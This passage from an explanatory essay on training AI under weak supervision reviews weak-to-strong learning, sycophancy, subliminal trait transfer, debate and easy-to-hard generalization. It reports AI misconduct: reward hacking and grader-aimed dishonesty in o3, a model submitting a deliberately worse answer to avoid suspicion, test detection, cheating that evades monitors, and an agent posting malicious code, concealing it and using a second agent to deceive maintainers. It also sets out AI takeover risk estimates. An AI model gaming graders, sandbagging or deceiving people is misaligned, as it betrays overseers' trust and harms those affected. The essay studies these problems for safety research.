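| Student, randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% | 38.1% |
| Student, trusted weak labels | 87.1% | 44.1% |
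| Student, correct labels | 87.0% | 39.9% |

On chess, the student did better with trusted labels than with correct ones, partly because the "correct" move in the puzzle collection isn't always the best one. But most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles, since the student still scored 43.6% when Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the teacher's moves with the official ones on the same puzzles. The filter tended to choose easier puzzles, but this explains at most part of the advantage, because the student scored only 35.9% when trained on equally easy puzzles chosen without the filter.

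The researchers also built a chain in which each trained student taught a larger one. The 14-billion-parameter model at the end scored 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model. Without the filter, the chain reached only 39.1%. Burns and colleagues had also found that intermediate models helped on chess, but helped little on language questions and not at all on reward modelling.

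Trust filtering needs some correct labels to train the filter to recognize mistakes. For chess, these came from the same collection of puzzles. For the multiple-choice questions, a filter trained on one set of questions also worked on others, but it did worse when the task format changed. Results also depended on the models. In another model family, a 13-billion-parameter student scored 41.5% on chess with trusted labels and 54.5% with correct labels.

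### Drawing out knowledge and teaching something new

Before any training, the student in the table answered 79.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. That score gives a PGR of 0.78 when compared with the scores of the teacher and the student trained on correct labels. A high PGR therefore doesn't show that the teacher taught the student much. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring improvement from the untrained student's score instead. By their measure, training on randomly chosen weak labels produced 87% of the improvement that training on correct labels did.

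Burns and colleagues' results suggest that much of the students' ability came from pretraining, since a few correct examples in the prompt often helped the largest models about as much as fine-tuning did. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) draws out such abilities without any outside labels. It cites research in which pretrained models, given enough attempts at each problem, solved as many as versions with further training. A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 tries, so further training may only need to make the model succeed more often.

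Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, show that a student can get worse at some tasks if it copies the content of its lessons as well as their style. They wanted GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate, and used a weaker model, Falcon 7B, as the teacher. Falcon's replies sounded like a pirate but contained factual mistakes, such as naming John Wayne as the star of a Paul Newman film. After fine-tuning on these replies, GPT-3.5 talked like a pirate but failed to list words that rhyme with "instruct", which it could do before.

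The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 some of Falcon's replies as examples and asked it to answer the other questions itself. GPT-3.5 picked up the style and named the right actor. The researchers could then train the model on these improved answers. Falcon's examples only had to show the style, because the facts came from GPT-3.5's pretraining.

It is harder to tell the two apart when the only evidence is a better score. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that neither a gain after fine-tuning nor one after reinforcement learning shows that a model has a new ability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from its training labels. Their measure is

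$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - nL,$$

where $\ell_i$ is how surprising the model finds label $i$ just before training on it, and $L$ is how surprising it finds an average new label once training is over. Both are in bits. A yes-or-no label costs one bit if the model has no idea of the answer, and about 0.1 bits if it gives the right answer a probability of 93%.

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 labels, and both start with a loss of one bit per label and end at 0.1. The first already has the ability and only has to identify the task. Its loss stays at one bit per label for the first ten examples and is 0.1 bits from then on, so it absorbs 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. The second has to learn the task from scratch. Its loss falls steadily from one bit to 0.1 over all 1,000 labels, so it absorbs about 450 bits.

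A teacher that only has to indicate the task can probably make many mistakes without doing much harm. If the student has to learn the content from the labels, it matters more which mistakes the labels contain. Weak labels can still teach something new. For example, Oh and colleagues' student had no pretraining, so it must have learned about tails from the pictures and the teacher's labels.

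## Which findings carry over to training AI on limited human supervision

The researchers who trained strong models on weak labels withheld the correct answers from training, so they could use them to measure how well each model did. People who train a model to do what they can't do themselves won't have correct answers to check against. The human cases offer some guidance, but each finding depended on conditions that AI training may not meet.

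### Raters' random errors and shared biases

Simon averaged out his parents' random errors but made their consistent mistake more regular. A model trained on human ratings can do the same if the raters' lapses vary and it doesn't memorize each one.

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, found signs that it does. They trained a model with only 125 million parameters on some human preference ratings, had it label the rest, and trained larger models on its labels. The larger models scored slightly higher than copies trained on the human ratings. Where the small model disagreed with the human rater, the reply it preferred was the better one nearly half the time. The small model resembles the formulas that copied psychologists, which applied a person's preferences more consistently than the person did. But another AI model scored the results, so the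 test could not reveal any bias that this model shared with the raters.

The best-studied bias of this kind is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that raters may prefer replies that feel supportive, or may share the user's misconception. Either way, the reward model learns to give agreement a higher score. In an idealized version of the training that follows, the probability of a reply $y$ becomes

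$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is its probability before training, $r(y)$ is its score from the reward model, and $\beta$ is how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and agreeing scores one point higher than correcting. After training, the model agrees 54% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 90% of the time with $\beta = 3$. Simon boosted whichever form was already most common, but this training can make a less common response the most common one.

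Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions with known answers, after adding a user's wrong opinion to each. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than replies that corrected the mistake. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often a reward model that had favoured the right answer switched to favouring a wrong one when a user suggested it. The rate ranged from about 12% to 87%, depending on the model and the test.

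The raters may be less to blame than this implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how often people preferred the more agreeable reply with how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in three large collections of human preferences. They chose the more agreeable reply more often, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

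The results also depended on who rated the replies. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Developers can therefore reduce this bias by changing how they collect ratings, but that is harder for a misconception that everyone shares. Inappropriate agreement also has causes other than ratings. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised it by about 7 points.

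### Traits that pass from one model to another

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that a student trained this way can do better than one trained on the original data, because the teacher has already removed some of the noise, but that it can also keep the teacher's persistent errors however much data it gets. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a student may exaggerate its teacher's social biases, and that each further round of such training makes this worse.

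Some traits pass between models through data that seem unrelated to them. In one experiment in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) told a teacher model that its favourite colour was emerald and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on the numbers became more likely to name emerald as its favourite, but its preference for green rose even more. In 75% of 900 such tests, covering colours, animals and cities, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite.

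This kind of transmission seems fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only when they used LoRA, which saves computation by training a small add-on to the model, and not when they trained all of the model's parameters. It also depended on the instructions the student saw. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal in 50% of replies with the same opening instructions as in training, and in 13 to 20% when the instructions were missing or different.

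This effect is also unlikely to be how human raters pass on their biases. In Zhao and Zhong's experiments, teacher and student started out as the same model, and *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that transfer is noisier between different families of model. A person and a language model have much less in common than two language models do. The same paper found that more generated data can make hidden traits easier to recover from the student, so adding data doesn't protect against the effect where it occurs.

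### Training on answers a computer can check

Nurses and weather forecasters learned things nobody had taught them because they saw how their judgements turned out. This depended on reliable signs and prompt feedback, and Go provides both. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, with the rules but no human games, and learned only by playing against itself. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

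Mathematics and programming come close to providing them too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how developers moved beyond human ratings to "verifiable rewards" for models that reason through problems. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer or runs the code, and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Nobody has to be able to solve the problem, as long as the program can check a solution.

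AI systems can now find proofs that mathematicians had failed to find for decades, and in 2026 several of these came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they meant, since Lean would also accept a valid proof of a different theorem. We can't tell from these results how much of the ability came from training on checkable answers, because the models had also learned from a huge amount of human mathematics.

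AI has progressed more slowly on tasks that no program can mark. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This fits the finding that, among people, practice explained much more of the variation in performance in games than in professions. But open-ended tasks also tend to be longer and harder to score, so the lack of outcome feedback may only partly explain the gap.

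### Models that aim at the grade

Kentucky's schools raised their scores on the state test far more than on a national test that had no consequences for them. This can happen whenever a learner benefits from a score and can raise it without learning what it is supposed to measure. Reinforcement learning creates those conditions by design, because it reinforces whatever behavior raises the score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an early case in 2016. A program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race.

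Language models can also respond to what they have learned about the grader. This is hard to detect, because a model that aims at the grade and one that aims at the intended goal behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the company's leaders valued honesty while the automated grader rewarded finishing the task. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

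| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore much more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, but much less honest when it had learned the opposite. If an evaluation had happened to reward honesty, the late version would have looked like an improvement.

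Neither version had gone through safety training, so the figures don't show how a released model would behave. But Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained access to the correct answers and then handed in a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

When people grade a model's work, the model can raise its score by becoming more convincing. In a 2024 study, Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and others gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's programs or its answers to questions about a long text. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people approved its incorrect work rose by 24% on the questions and 18% on the programs.

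Punishing a model for cheating that a monitor detects may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, as Hu, Ward and colleagues explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026). They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. The method also removed some cheating that the monitor had not caught, though they tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

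### Debate between AI systems

Students who discuss a question can sometimes find an answer that none of them had at first, if they make different mistakes and can recognize a good reason when they hear one. Two copies of a language model are likely to make the same mistakes, so in AI debate, researchers assign the two models opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. This guarantees disagreement, but a debater trained to win has no reason to accept the other's point, and being willing to do so helped Ana and Ben with their genetics problem.

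Debate has worked well when the judge can verify part of the evidence. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models argue about stories that the judges could not read, but a tool confirmed which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help. But the debaters' advantage was that they had read the text. Following an argument that requires more intelligence might be harder for a judge than checking a quotation.

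Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, varied which models debated and which judged, using questions from a reading test and a set of difficult science problems. GPT-4o is the stronger of the two models. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Debaters | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
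| GPT-4o defends the right answer, GPT-4 Turbo the wrong one | 67.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo defends the right answer, GPT-4o the wrong one | 60.3% | 57.4% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge matters more than a stronger debater. The first row supports this, but in the second row the stronger judge did slightly worse. GPT-4o may have favoured arguments it had written itself. Both judges were less accurate when the better debater defended the wrong answer. Debate can work with superhuman models only if the advantage of defending the truth outweighs any difference in the debaters' skill. Using equally skilled debaters helps, but the wrong answer may still be easier to argue for on some questions.

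### Training on easy problems

A coach can help a player who is stronger than they are by choosing what to practise, although the evidence for this is thin even in humans. This only works if the player can apply what they learn from the exercises to situations the coach couldn't handle. For AI, people could write or mark answers to problems they understand, train a model on those answers, and then use the model on harder problems.

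Training on easy questions works fairly well when the aim is to get correct answers. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy questions with known answers, and these models often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. Easy questions can even be the better choice, because people make more mistakes when labelling hard ones. The choice of task also mattered in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chess experiment.

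These models already had a lot of relevant knowledge from pretraining, so the easy questions may have done little more than show them what kind of answer to give. That might be enough for a model to apply its knowledge of physics to a harder physics problem. It is less clear that honesty carries over in the same way. Suppose one model gives honest answers, and another gives whatever answers will pass the check. On problems that people can check, the two behave identically, so training reinforces both. They behave differently on the hard problems, where nobody can tell which model is honest.

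Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, said in a lecture that AI systems can detect when they are being tested and adjust to what the evaluator seems to be looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A chess coach is in an easier position than someone evaluating such a system, because a player has little reason to play well in practice and differently in a tournament, and tournament results are public.

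### How an AI student differs from a human one

A language model learns from far more examples than any person does. This helps average out random errors, but it also lets the model learn its teachers' systematic errors more precisely. Practice on this scale also makes flaws in the grading easier to find. If one attempt in 100,000 finds a way to cheat, a student who makes 1,000 attempts has a 1% chance of finding it, while a model that makes a million will find it about ten times, and training will reinforce it each time.

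Pretraining gives a model knowledge that its supervisors lack, since no rater has read as widely. But the pretraining text contains common misconceptions, so a model and its rater may make the same mistake for the same reason, as the biology teachers in Oklahoma and their students did. The text also contains a lot about what people believe and like to hear, which could help a model predict its raters' mistakes.

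Human teachers and students have similar bodies and senses and have usually grown up in similar societies, so a pupil who is told to tidy a room knows not to throw everything away. Language models have also learned a lot about such unstated wishes, much of it from text. But a teacher can also use memories of being a student to guess what a pupil has misunderstood, yet many science teachers still couldn't predict the most common wrong answer. People have no such memories to help them guess how a language model will go wrong.

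Students also aim at grades, but most have other reasons to learn, and they eventually leave school for jobs in which exam technique is of little use. A model's training may consist entirely of graded tasks, and the grades change the model directly. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that continued training of this kind can make the grader's preferences count for more, although safety training might counteract that.

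### Ability and goals

The human studies measured almost nothing but ability. Researchers tested whether Simon signed correctly and whether pupils could do arithmetic, but not whether the students had adopted their teachers' aims. Someone can learn chess from a coach who values beautiful play, surpass the coach, and still care only about winning.

AI training has to achieve both, and success at one doesn't guarantee the other. A proof checker can make a model better at mathematics than any of its developers, but it provides no information about which theorems people want or what the model should refuse to do for the sake of a proof. The goals people intend are in some ways like the ASL handshape for a vehicle, which Simon could learn only from other people, however clever he was. A language model has an advantage over Simon because it has read what millions of people say they want, but it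 may know what they want without acting on it. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes Hinton making a similar point, that getting a model to produce answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended".

Field also reports an example Christiano gave of a capable system ignoring what people wanted. In a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public software site to complete its task. When the software's maintainers stood in the way, it hid what it had done and used a second agent, posing as an ordinary user, to persuade them that the request was reasonable.

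### Whether better methods will be enough

Kim and colleagues believe that people can align systems far more capable than themselves. They accept that current methods fall short, because people can't reliably judge work that is beyond them. But they argue that a model can learn to make good use of what it already knows without perfect labels, if the gap between the model and its supervisor is moderate. They therefore propose alternating between improving a model's abilities and improving its alignment with human values, so that the gap never becomes too large.

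Some of the evidence is encouraging. Tao and Li's tiny model provided useful preference labels for models a hundred times its size, and Anthropic's AI agents closed 85% of the gap on deception. Support for proceeding in small steps is weaker, because Burns and colleagues' intermediate models did not help predict which replies people prefer, the closest of their tasks to learning human values.

Christiano is much more worried. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Field reports his argument that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In an interview that month (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down significantly.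 According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control, and he hopes AI systems will help find a solution.

The good behavior of today's models doesn't settle the disagreement. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. Christiano agrees with Kim and colleagues that today's methods won't be enough for superhuman systems. They differ more over whether better methods will arrive in time. Kim and colleagues' plan requires developers to hold back a model's abilities until its values have caught up, while Christiano thinks there is about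 a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.
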